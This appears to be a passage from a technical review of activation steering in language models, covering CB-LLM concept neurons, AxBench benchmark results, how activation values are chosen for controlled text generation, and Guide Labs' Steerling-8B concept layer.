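A classifier's default answer distorts the score most when an experiment requests only one class. In one test on product reviews, the target was always a positive review of clothing. Broken text scored 99.4% on sentiment, which looks like near-perfect control, but only 9.7% on topic, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six topics. Testing every class equally often, as Sun and colleagues did, prevents this kind of inflation, and reporting a score for each class would be more informative than reporting only the average.

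Another weakness of the classifier is that it must choose a class even for a text that belongs to none. In a smaller check, Bing and Shao had an AI judge decide separately whether each of three requested attributes was present. Guessing would have produced about 1.2 matches out of 3. Texts from well-chosen concept values averaged 2.45, but the broken texts averaged 0.80 because many expressed none of the attributes. A judge that can answer "neither" is therefore much better at detecting this kind of failure, although the check covered only 20 texts per method.

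### Is the text still fluent?

Sun and colleagues state on their project page that CB-LLM is steerable without sacrificing generation quality. The perplexities support a weaker claim, because CB-LLM's is higher than the fine-tuned model's on three of the four datasets. On Yelp it is almost twice as high (13.03 against 6.62), so the scoring model gave CB-LLM's tokens a typical probability of 7.7%, compared with 15.1% for the fine-tuned model's. It is 37% higher on SST2 and 46% higher on AG News, but 9% lower on DBpedia.

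When the experiment was repeated with other backbones, steerability ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 with Llama2-13B and from 0.62 to 0.85 with Mistral-7B, so the method doesn't depend on one backbone. But perplexity was higher than the fine-tuned model's in seven of these eight comparisons. Over all three backbones, it was higher in ten of twelve, and the median ratio was about 1.5. The largest increase was on SST2 with Llama2-13B, from 31.29 to 78.86.

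Sun and colleagues argue that small differences in perplexity don't matter, because the perplexity of text that lacks fluency can quickly rise to around 500. This is a good reason to think CB-LLM's output is not gibberish. But a doubling is not a small difference, and texts with perplexities far below 500 may still differ in quality.

CB-LLM's perplexity on Yelp and AG News was nearly the same without adversarial training, so adversarial training doesn't explain most of the increase there. On SST2, however, perplexity was 59.19 without adversarial training and 116.22 with it. All the SST2 figures are high, possibly because the dataset consists of short lower-case fragments with odd spacing, such as "it 's laughing at us ." Text that imitates this style perfectly can still get a high perplexity from Llama3-8B. The table doesn't include Llama3-8B's perplexity on real SST2 sentences, which would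 be needed to separate style from quality.

A more basic problem is that the perplexity figures may not describe steered text. Sun and colleagues specify that the scored texts were generated without a prompt, but not whether a concept neuron was set to 100 during generation, which matters a great deal at such a high activation. If it was, then even very strong steering reduces fluency only moderately. If the neurons were at their ordinary values, the perplexity and the steerability score describe different texts, and the table doesn't show how fluent the steered texts are.

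Even when perplexity is computed on the right texts, dull, repetitive writing can get a better (lower) score. Suppose a model writes a sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 2%, and then repeats it nine times. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so suppose each repeated token has a probability of 90%. The original sentence has a perplexity of 50, but the whole text has a perplexity of only about 1.6.

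Repetition does not always lower perplexity. The broken reviews that Bing and Shao generated included loops, but the words repeated in an irregular order, which kept perplexity high. Measuring variety as well would catch the exact loop in the example, but variety can also mislead, because random combinations of words are very varied. One common measure divides the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. In one of Bing and Shao's experiments, jumbled text scored 0.50 on this measure. Keeping the concept values closer to those seen in training improved control and lowered perplexity from 131.6 to around 20, but variety fell to about 0.30.

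Perplexity can't measure whether an answer is relevant if the scoring model never sees the question. A fluent paragraph about football gets the same perplexity whether the user asked about football or about tax. A judge model can read both the question and the answer and rate relevance separately from fluency.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used such a judge to compare about a dozen ways of detecting and steering concepts. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 72 texts that express it, and paired these with 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model to train the methods that need examples.

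To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions from a public collection called AlpacaEval and let it write up to 128 tokens while the intervention was active. The judge rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- how well it incorporates the concept (*c*)
- how well it relates to the instruction (*i*)
- how fluent it is (*f*)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), and is zero if any rating is zero. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks how to boil an egg, a well-written paragraph about the bridge that never mentions an egg gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0. A good recipe with one clumsy reference to the bridge gets 1, 2 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.5. A method therefore can't make up for ignoring the instruction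 by expressing the concept strongly.

Wu and colleagues tested each steering method at 14 strengths. For each concept, they chose the best strength on five instructions and measured the final score on five others, so that no method could benefit from a strength that happened to work on the test instructions. The table gives the average scores and how often each method beat sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on the same concept, counting ties as half a win.

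| Method | What it does | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions written by another language model | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small module that edits activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Trains small additional matrices | 0.615 | 82.5% |
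| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE features | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE features chosen with labelled data | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 48.8% |
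| Linear probe | Adds the direction a trained classifier uses | 0.098 | 43.0% |

On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT scored within 0.01 of each other at both layers. On the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77, plausibly because larger models follow instructions better. If so, prompting is probably an even stronger competitor on current models, which are far more capable.

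The SAE features' average score of 0.165 means that at least about five in six responses got a zero on one or more of the three questions, because a response with no zeros scores at least 1. The failures were also concentrated in certain concepts. On one layer of the smaller model, another method, a learned steering vector, averaged only 0.001 and can hardly have won on any concept, yet its win rate against SAE features was 32%. Nearly all of that must come from ties, which count as half a win, so SAE features also scored zero on roughly 64% of the concepts. Because the average combines many features that didn't work at all with a minority that did, it can't be used to predict how well a feature for insults would work.

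AxBench also confirms on a larger scale that detecting a concept is different from controlling it. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe reached 0.940, nearly matching the best method, but ranked near the bottom at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled data raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

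For every method, increasing the steering strength made responses less relevant to the instruction. It also increased the presence of the concept more or less steadily in the later layers, but in the earlier layers the presence of the concept rose and then fell. The right strength therefore depends on the layer as well as the concept, and a comparison at a single strength could rank the methods in almost any order.

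### Objections to AxBench

SAE features may have done badly partly because their descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A feature with a wrong description scores badly for failing to produce something it never represented. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAE features came close to LoRA's score when they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure. This is a good reason not to treat 0.165 as the limit of what SAE features can do. Prompting still leads, since it scored well above LoRA, and the need for labelled examples removes some of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders.

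The judge is only moderately reliable. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), five people each rated 30 steered responses as a check on AxBench. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people disagree considerably about these questions. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of the random disagreement, but it doesn't remove consistent biases in the judge's ratings.

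Such preferences are plausible because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and gave both the ratings used to choose the steering strength and the final scores. Methods that learn from its examples may have picked up its way of expressing a concept, which would give them an advantage over SAE features. Scoring with an independent judge could show how large any such advantage is.

AxBench has a further limitation for toxicity. It tests whether a method can add a concept to a response that would normally lack it, whereas reducing toxic text requires removing a concept that would otherwise appear. Raising a neuron's activation might be very effective at producing insults, while lowering it might have little effect because other parts of the network can produce the same insults.

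### What a sound test needs

A sound test would start with the kinds of prompts people actually send. A test of whether steering a neuron reduces insults should include heated arguments and requests to edit rude messages as well as harmless questions. The test can't show a reduction if the unsteered model almost never produces insults on the chosen prompts, but using only deliberate provocations would leave unmeasured how steering affects users who aren't trying to provoke the model.

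An experimenter should test a steering method at several strengths and publish all the results. Methods should be compared by how much of the concept remains at a given level of relevance and fluency, because any method can score well on one measure by doing badly on the others. The experimenter should then fix one setting. AxBench chooses a new strength for every concept, but a deployed chatbot needs a strength that works on unseen questions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests methods with one fixed configuration and separately measures control, preserved capabilities and robustness under stress.

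The judge should not share training data with the steered model or help choose the steering strength, and it needs a way to answer that a text expresses none of the concepts. The order of the questions also matters, because a rater who knows the target concept can excuse clumsy text that mentions it. In a human study for *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), raters judged the fluency of the response before they saw the instruction, then saw the concept last, and couldn't change earlier ratings. The study also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because raters couldn't tell whether a text full of commas was a successful result or a broken one.

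A useful response must at least be relevant to the prompt, but a relevant response can still be wrong. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* keeps AxBench's three ratings and adds established tests of particular tasks, using fixed scoring rules where possible. *RealControlBench* (2026) argues for checking whether the model still completes the task, such as reaching the right answer after steering has shortened its reasoning, and whether control lasts over several exchanges. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) extends such testing to other languages, checking that the model writes in the requested language and that its answer stays relevant. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues study how well models meet users' goals in general. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, they warn that single scores can hide changes in behaviour that nobody asked for. For instance, steering a toxicity neuron might make a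 model more polite but also less willing to discuss racism.

The test should also include a model steered only by its prompt. Sun and colleagues list the fine-tuned Llama3-8B as having no steerability because it has no concept neurons, but one could start its text with "Sports news:" and have the same classifier judge the result. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an instruction to stay polite. A concept neuron could still be worth having if it did no better than this, for example because users can't override a fixed activation with a prompt, as they might an instruction. Testing this robustness requires prompts that try to override the instruction.

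## How activation values are chosen, and why a wrong choice breaks the text

A model with a concept layer learns which words go with the concept activations produced by existing texts, such as a complaint about cold tacos. A user who wants a new negative review of a Mexican restaurant has only the labels "negative" and "Mexican", and no text from which to compute activations. Someone therefore has to choose the activation values, and a bad choice can turn the output into gibberish.

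### Four ways to choose the values

The simplest way to choose activation values is to use the same large number for every concept, as Sun and colleagues did with 100. This takes no data or computation, but a value that suits one concept may be too weak or too strong for another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a related shortcut that adds a concept's learned direction to the model's activations, using one strength setting for all concepts.

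Activation values can also be chosen by optimisation. Concept layers often come with classifiers that predict each concept from the activations. An optimiser can adjust an initial set of activations step by step until these classifiers assign the target labels with high confidence. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion.

One can also copy the activations of a reference text, in this case an existing negative review of a Mexican restaurant. These values are certain to be realistic, but someone must first find a matching text, and its activations also reflect unwanted details, such as a remark about the parking.

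A small network can predict the activations from the labels. Training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the activations of real texts with those labels, so the best prediction is the average of those activations. If three texts with the same labels give a unit activations of 2, 3 and 7, the network should predict 4.

### A test with four attributes

Bing and Shao compared optimised, copied and predicted values on the same trained models. Their design has three parts:

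- An encoder averages a language model's vectors over a whole review. A small network for each attribute turns the result into 32 numbers, and a linear classifier reads the attribute's label from them. Four attributes therefore take 128 numbers, and no single number has a name of its own.
- An injector converts these 128 numbers, *z*, into an edit at every layer of the generator. In most of the models, it replaces the layer's vector *h* with (1 + *s*(*z*)) · *h* + *b*(*z*), entry by entry, where *s* and *b* are learned functions.
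- The generator is a pretrained transformer with small LoRA matrices. During training, it learns to reproduce the review that the encoder has just read.

The reviews come from Fyelp, a restaurant dataset in the benchmark that Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. Each review is labeled for sentiment, tense, the writer's gender and one of five cuisines or venues (American, Mexican, Asian, bar and dessert), which makes 40 combinations. The score is the average accuracy over the four attributes. Guessing gives 50% on the first three and 20% on cuisine, for an average of 42.5%.

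The benchmark scores text with its own four RoBERTa classifiers, which are separate from the model's internal ones. Zhong and colleagues report that, on real reviews, these classifiers are right 98.7% of the time on sentiment, 88.6% on tense, 78.0% on cuisine and 70.7% on gender. Real reviews would therefore average about 84%, which is a better reference point for steered text than 100%, although steered text can score higher if it is more stereotyped than real reviews.

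The benchmark also tests combinations that are absent from the training data. One split withholds a single combination, and the other withholds 20 of the 40. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

| Backbone | Optimised, 39 seen | Copied, 1 unseen | Predicted, 1 unseen | Optimised, 20 unseen | Copied, 20 unseen | Predicted, 20 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 43.0 | 47.6 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 55.9 |
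| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 46.9 | 49.8 | 61.5 | – | 46.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 41.5 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5B) | 45.3 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 60.5 |

The main comparison is between 41–47% for optimised values and 55–76% for predicted ones, but these figures come from different combinations. Bing and Shao reported optimised values on the 39 seen combinations because broken text can score well on the single withheld one, a negative, present-tense review of an American restaurant by a man. The judges tend to label broken text "negative", "present" and "male", and Llama's output with optimised values scored 64.2% on this combination despite an average perplexity of 1,181. On the 39 seen combinations, predicted values scored 67.7% with the smaller GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama, so the like-for-like gap is larger than in the main comparison.

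The distortion probably also affects the split with 20 unseen combinations, which they describe as free of it and where the predicted values lead by 7.4 to 18.8 points. On the 20 combinations that the models had seen, optimised values scored 40.1% with the smaller GPT-2, 34.5% with Llama and 34.8% with Qwen. Averaging each of these with the score on the unseen half gives 44.3%, 42.6% and 43.8%, all close to 42.5%. If a judge gave every text the same labels, the scores over all 40 combinations would average exactly 42.5%, but they would be higher on one half than the other if the labels were unevenly divided. The optimised values therefore seem to have had almost no control over the text in either half. Over both halves, predicted values averaged 65.1% with GPT-2 and 78.2% with Llama.

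### Why the optimised values fail

The optimiser minimises the classifiers' loss, which doesn't limit how large the activations become. For an attribute with two labels, the loss is log(1 + *e*^−*d*), where *d* is the target label's lead over the other in the classifier's raw scores. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a lead of 4 gives 0.018 and a lead of 8 gives 0.0003. Since the classifier is linear, doubling all 32 activations doubles the lead, so once the classifier favours the target label, scaling them up further always reduces the loss a little more.

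Bing and Shao computed the mean and standard deviation of each activation over 4,000 training reviews, then measured how many standard deviations the values were from the mean. Optimised values were 3.3 to 3.7 standard deviations away, compared with about 1.0 for a real review's activations and 0.5 to 0.6 for predicted values.

The injector had only learned to handle activations from the usual region. With Llama, the optimised values made it change the first layer's vector by 3.3 times the vector's size, and the last layer's by 85 times. On average, the change was 40 times as large as the one a reference text produced. An edit that large overwhelms what the layer had computed about grammar and context, and the output was the mixture of repetition and irrelevant prose described earlier.

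However, the growth through the layers can't be the whole explanation, because control failed just as completely in the smaller GPT-2, where the average change was only 2.7 times what a reference text produced. Bing and Shao acknowledge that they can't fully explain why backbones react so differently to similar distances.

Stopping the optimiser too early did not cause the failure. All scores stayed within five points of chance across nine combinations of step size and number of steps on GPT-2 and three on Llama, with up to 1,000 steps instead of the usual 50.

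### What a penalty on distance restores

If distance causes the failure, keeping the optimised values near the training values should fix it. Bing and Shao changed the optimiser's objective to penalise this distance, and tried several versions of the penalty. The scores below are for the seen combinations, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Choice of values | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama-3.2 (1B) |
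|---|---|---|
| Optimised, no penalty | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Penalty for distance from the overall average | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Penalty for distance from the target label's average | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Random draw from a learned distribution of activations | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Predicted average | 67.7 | 81.7 |

Another version penalized only values more than two standard deviations from the average. It still raised accuracy by 8.5 points on GPT-2 and 9.0 on Llama. This is good evidence that distance from the average causes much of the damage, because the improvement can't come merely from pulling every value toward the average.

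Realistic activations can still fail to produce what the user requested. The penalty sharply lowered GPT-2's perplexity but restored less of the control. The best version closed only 72% of the gap in accuracy to predicted values on GPT-2, and 28% on Llama. On GPT-2, accuracy peaked at 57.4% with a weak penalty and fell to 48.7% with one 30 times as strong, presumably because pulling activations towards the average also removed the differences between labels.

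Bing and Shao suggest that similar safeguards protect other methods that steer with a classifier, including PPLM. But on Fyelp, PPLM scores 42.5% and 40.6% for unseen combinations in the two splits, which is no better than chance. Its safeguards may keep text readable when it steers one attribute, but they evidently don't give it control over four.

### Averages and single examples

Predicted values also did better than copied ones in seven of the eight comparisons on unseen combinations. Bing and Shao attribute this to averaging, which removes the peculiarities of individual reviews. In GPT-2 Medium, activations varied more among reviews with identical labels (standard deviation 0.43) than the averages did between label combinations (0.33), so a single review's activations reflect its peculiarities more than its labels.

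They tested this by averaging the activations of several reviews with the same labels. On seen combinations, the smaller GPT-2 scored 61.5% with one review, 63.7% with 64 and 68.1% with 256, about the same as the 67.7% for predicted values. The score rose with more reviews, as their explanation predicts. But averaging 64 reviews should already have removed over 98% of the random variance, and two thirds of the improvement came after that point. The same jump appears in the other split. Either the runs with 256 reviews differed in some other way, or averaging does something besides removing noise.

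### Controlling several attributes together

Reducing toxicity should leave other attributes, such as the topic or the writer's opinion, unchanged. The number of attribute combinations grows quickly, so training data will rarely cover them all. On unseen combinations, using activations predicted by the network worked 2.6 to 9.5 points better than using the average activations of the most similar seen combination, so the network had learned something about how the attributes combine.

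Averaging accuracy over attributes overstates how well this control works. In one run on the withheld combination, Llama with predicted activation values got sentiment right in 98.1% of texts, tense in 75.0%, gender in 67.6% and cuisine in 64.9%. If the errors were independent, only about 32% of texts would have all four right, although some of the counted errors are mistakes by the judges.

Changing one attribute while keeping the others the same was much harder. Bing and Shao took a review's activations and replaced the 32 numbers for one attribute with those of a review that differed in every label. They then checked whether the new text had the new label and kept the other three. On Fyelp, this joint score was 0.063 with Llama and 0.047 with Qwen, compared with 0.025 for random guessing. They treat this as a supplementary check, but it suggests that reducing insults without affecting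 the rest of a text would be difficult. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) proposes representing each concept as a region of activation space instead of a single direction, and combining concepts with the logical operations AND, OR and NOT.

CTRL, a much simpler method, was also competitive. It fine-tunes a model on texts preceded by their label codes, so that a user can request attributes in the prompt. With GPT-2 Medium, it scored 68.3% when one combination was unseen and 65.3% when half were, compared with 61.5% and 59.5% for predicted activations. The comparison is only approximate because Zhong and colleagues averaged over 40 splits of the first kind and 10 of the second, while Bing and Shao used one of each.

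### How far this applies to CB-LLM

Bing and Shao limit their claim to models with an injector trained on an encoder's activations. CB-LLM has no such injector, and Bing and Shao never optimised its concept neurons. Their experiments used English text, mostly reviews, and for several attributes the backbones had at most three billion parameters. Some results come from a single training run.

A simpler test on Yelp reviews used sentiment as the only attribute and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the backbone. Under the RoBERTa judge that Sun and colleagues used, the model scored 0.964 with predicted values and 0.895 with copied ones, while CB-LLM scored 0.950 with its fixed value. A fixed value can evidently work well in CB-LLM. The lead of 0.014 is weak evidence of which way of choosing values is better, because the two models also differ in architecture and training.

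CB-LLM's edit sets one neuron to 100 and the rest to 0, which moves the activations in the same direction as optimisation would. The concept loss applies the softmax directly to the concept neurons, so an optimiser would raise the target neuron without limit and push the others to zero. An activation of 100 is probably well outside the usual range, since the concept loss is already close to zero at 10.

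A large activation value probably does less damage in CB-LLM, which has only one matrix after the concept layer. It may even be necessary, because a typical activation of the sport neuron might be too weak to outweigh the unlabelled units if they still push the text toward another topic. One way to test this is to record the neuron's activations on real sports stories, then steer with their average and with several multiples of it.

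### Stronger edits in ordinary models

AxBench showed that strong edits also make responses less relevant in models without a concept layer. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes. For each prompt, they took one answer that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference for the concept, and their sum measures utility, the model's ability to give a valid answer. Suppose steering lowers the probabilities from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.0009 and 0.0001. Preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1, but utility falls from 0.04 to 0.001.

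With all three methods, preference rose steadily with edit strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that strong edits move activations out of the region the model can handle. Their curves fit the data closely, but this is weaker evidence than the distances Bing and Shao measured. The utility measure is also flawed because it falls whenever the model switches to different wording, even if the new wording is just as good.

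One precaution is therefore to limit the edited activation to the feature's natural range, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does. Another is to move activations along the curved region that real ones occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that this gives more natural output than moving them in a straight line. One can also check the length of the edited vectors afterwards. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), they stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, a range about the same as the natural variation between inputs.

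### Internal readings and generated text

Setting individual neurons to realistic values doesn't guarantee control either, as Harada and Hamada found in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026). They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion, and looked for neurons whose activations separated one trait's statements from the rest. To steer towards a trait, they set its neurons to the 99th percentile of their observed activations and the current trait's neurons to the 1st percentile.

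Editing the top 30% of neurons in one layer made a linear classifier trained on that layer's activations predict the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. But it had almost no effect when the model had to name the trait. Editing the top 30% across the whole model worked better, though success reached only about 50% at best, and the model often answered "extraversion" when the target was a different trait.

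This is evidence of a gap between readings and output even in an easy task, where the model only had to produce a one-word label. Generating free text gives the rest of the network many more opportunities to counteract an edit. The percentiles may also be less safe than they look, because setting nearly a third of the neurons to extremes at once can create a combination that no real text produces, even though each neuron has reached its value before.

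Lowering activations had a different effect from raising them. It removed the current trait without determining what replaced it. When Harada and Hamada only suppressed the current trait's neurons, the internal reading scattered among the other four traits, and it changed to the target about a quarter as often as to the remaining three combined. Someone who suppresses an insult neuron has the same problem, since the insult might be replaced by a polite reply, a different kind of abuse or an incoherent sentence.

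## Language models trained from scratch with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, had a concept layer from its first training step. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and described it in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. CB-LLM's concept layer has to work with a backbone that already had its own way of representing text, whereas Guide Labs hoped that a layer present from the start would organise the whole network around concepts people can name. It trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion in a second stage, mid-training. The figures for Steerling-8B below come from Guide Labs.

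Aya Ismail, a co-founder of the company, had already worked on a similar model for proteins in 2024. It filled in missing amino acids instead of missing words, and each unit in its concept layer stood for a property of the protein. A linear layer connected these units to the output, so a user could raise a property's value to get a sequence with more of it. Proteins suit this method because a program can compute some of their properties, such as molecular weight, directly from the sequence. No such calculation can determine whether a paragraph is insulting, so a concept layer for text depends on much less certain labels.

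### Writing by filling in blanks

Steerling-8B generates text by masked diffusion rather than from left to right. During training, the program replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several passes, in any order, before moving on to the next block. It can use all the earlier blocks and every token it has already filled in within the current one, including those further to the right.

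Guide Labs chose this design partly for steering. A concept such as legal advice usually takes a phrase to express. A model that can fill positions in any order can put that phrase in different places, while a left-to-right model has to respond to the steering at the next token.

### The concept library

An automatic labelling system called Atlas produced the concepts. The developers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, to tag each one. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded the groups that the model rated as incoherent, had it name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, about 38% of them scientific. Around 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only eight are categorized as "alignment-relevant".

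A small model then assigned concepts to all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Mistral rated these assignments on held-out chunks at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, so many of the labels fit only loosely.

The labels also apply to whole chunks, not to single words. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 at every token, and training compares the chunk's label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

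1 − Πₜ (1 − *k*ₜ)

If a chunk has three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One highly active token is enough to satisfy the label, even if it isn't the token that expresses the concept. For example, an "insult" activation could rise at the full stop after the insult.

### Each concept's contribution to a logit

At each position, the network produces a vector *h*. The concept layer rewrites it as a sum of three parts:

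*h* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + *ε*

The first part covers the named concepts, each of which has an activation *k*ᵢ and a learned vector *K*ᵢ. The second part covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which have the same kind of activations and vectors but no labels during training. The residual *ε* is what remains of *h* after subtracting the other two parts. From mid-training onward, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts can contribute at each position.

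The output layer multiplies this sum by a matrix, as in an ordinary language model. If *W*ᵧ is the matrix row for token *y*, then named concept *i* contributes

*k*ᵢ · (*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ)

to that token's logit. Suppose an insult concept has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the row for "idiot" is 2.5. The concept then adds 2 to the logit of "idiot". Setting its activation to zero would remove those 2 points and divide the word's odds by about 7.4, if everything else stayed the same.

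The residual *ε* must also stay fixed during the edit. It is defined as what remains of *h*, so recomputing it afterward would put back exactly what the edit removed.

Guide Labs tried to stop the other parts from encoding the named concepts. One loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, and in mid-training the company added a similar penalty for the residual. Training also randomly drops some of the residual so that the output layer can't depend on it too much. The correlation penalty detects only linear relationships, so it can miss more complicated leakage, as CB-LLM's adversarial classifier can.

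### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

The simplest way to steer such a model is to change a concept's activation in the sum. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes this for an earlier version of the design, where a user can set an activation to zero or scale it up or down. The formula gives the direct effect of the edit on every logit.

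To amplify a concept in Steerling-8B, however, Guide Labs intervenes earlier in the network. It scales the concept's vector to length one, multiplies it by a strength *γ*, and adds the result to the activations in every layer from a chosen one onward. The remaining layers process the altered activations non-linearly, so the formula no longer predicts the full effect.

Guide Labs sets the strength for each concept by dividing a fixed target by the largest amount that the concept's unit-length vector can add to any token's logit. With a target of 10, a concept that can add at most 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one that can add at most 2 gets 5. This makes concepts comparable in their direct effect on the output, but not in their effect through the intermediate layers.

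The program adds the concept only at positions that are still masked. Adding it where a word has already been chosen can't change that word, only how the model uses it to choose others. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, gives two reasons for the restriction. It matches training, where the model makes its predictions at masked positions, and it makes the steering fade as the block fills up, which helps preserve text quality. The first reason was only partly valid before mid-training, because the model had been trained to predict at masked positions but had not yet encountered an added concept vector.

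Suppression combines two edits. One adds the concept's vector with a negative strength. The other lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes:

new logit of *v* = old logit of *v* − *s* · ReLU(*e* · *W*ᵥ)

Here *e* is the concept's unit-length vector and *s* is the strength of suppression. Without the ReLU, the subtraction would also raise the logits of tokens that the concept makes less likely. With *s* at 10, the logit of a token whose dot product is −0.5 would rise by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 148. In the company's example, suppressing a concept for academic and commercial publishing without the ReLU promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint".

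The second edit is the same at every position, even where the concept is inactive. It works like a weighted list of discouraged words. For an insult concept, it would make "idiot" less likely both in abuse and in a discussion of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, and it would do little to prevent an insult made of ordinary words. The negative addition might prevent some of those insults, because it acts before the model has chosen its words. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* illustrates suppression only with the publishing example, which shows changes in logits, not a reduction measured over many texts.

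### Steering results

Guide Labs measured amplification in two tests. In February, Nguyen steered the model towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The June report used 72 randomly chosen concepts and a fixed prompt, with 128 tokens of output. In both, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well written it was, each from 0 to 2.

| Test | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
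|---|---|---|---|
| February, unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February, steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| June, before mid-training, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| June, before mid-training, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| June, before mid-training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| June, after mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The February test had no prompting baseline. Guide Labs added one in June by putting the concept's name and description before the prompt. Prompting did better overall. Steering expressed the concept somewhat more strongly but produced much worse text.

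Steering after mid-training nearly matched the score prompting had before mid-training, but the comparison is unfair because mid-training may well have made the model better at following prompts too. It also raised the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 29.8% to 46.4%. Guide Labs reports no prompting score after mid-training, so these results don't show whether steering now matches prompting.

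Before mid-training, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active, however strongly the program added their vectors. Guide Labs attributed this to the model not having been trained with added vectors, and included four short steering phases in mid-training. In each phase, the program added a concept's vector where the text expressed that concept. One loss rewarded a high activation for the concept, and another rewarded words that are unusually common in texts with its label.

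The company tested these phases separately on a run of 10 billion tokens. The harmonic mean was 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them, and scores on five ordinary benchmarks barely changed. This is good evidence that the phases improve steering. The comparison before and after mid-training is less informative because the data and several other settings changed too.

Guide Labs calculated the harmonic means from the average ratings, so they don't show whether the same texts scored well on both measures. If half the texts expressed the concept perfectly in unreadable prose and the other half were fluent but ignored it, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text failed. When the harmonic mean is calculated for each text and then averaged, the score after mid-training is 0.963 instead of 1.148. These scores aren't comparable with those from AxBench, whose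 judge also rated whether the response followed the instruction.

The Mistral model that judged the June test had also tagged the documents and named the concepts, so it may detect those concepts more readily than a human reader would. Guide Labs had people check the concept names but reports no human check of the steering scores.

### Demonstrations on harmful output

Nguyen mentions suppressing toxicity while preserving fluency as a possible use, but the demonstration of suppression is a single example about a tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit. The model is meant to answer without drawing on its concept for tenancy law. The February test, which used 2,000 samples, measured only amplification.

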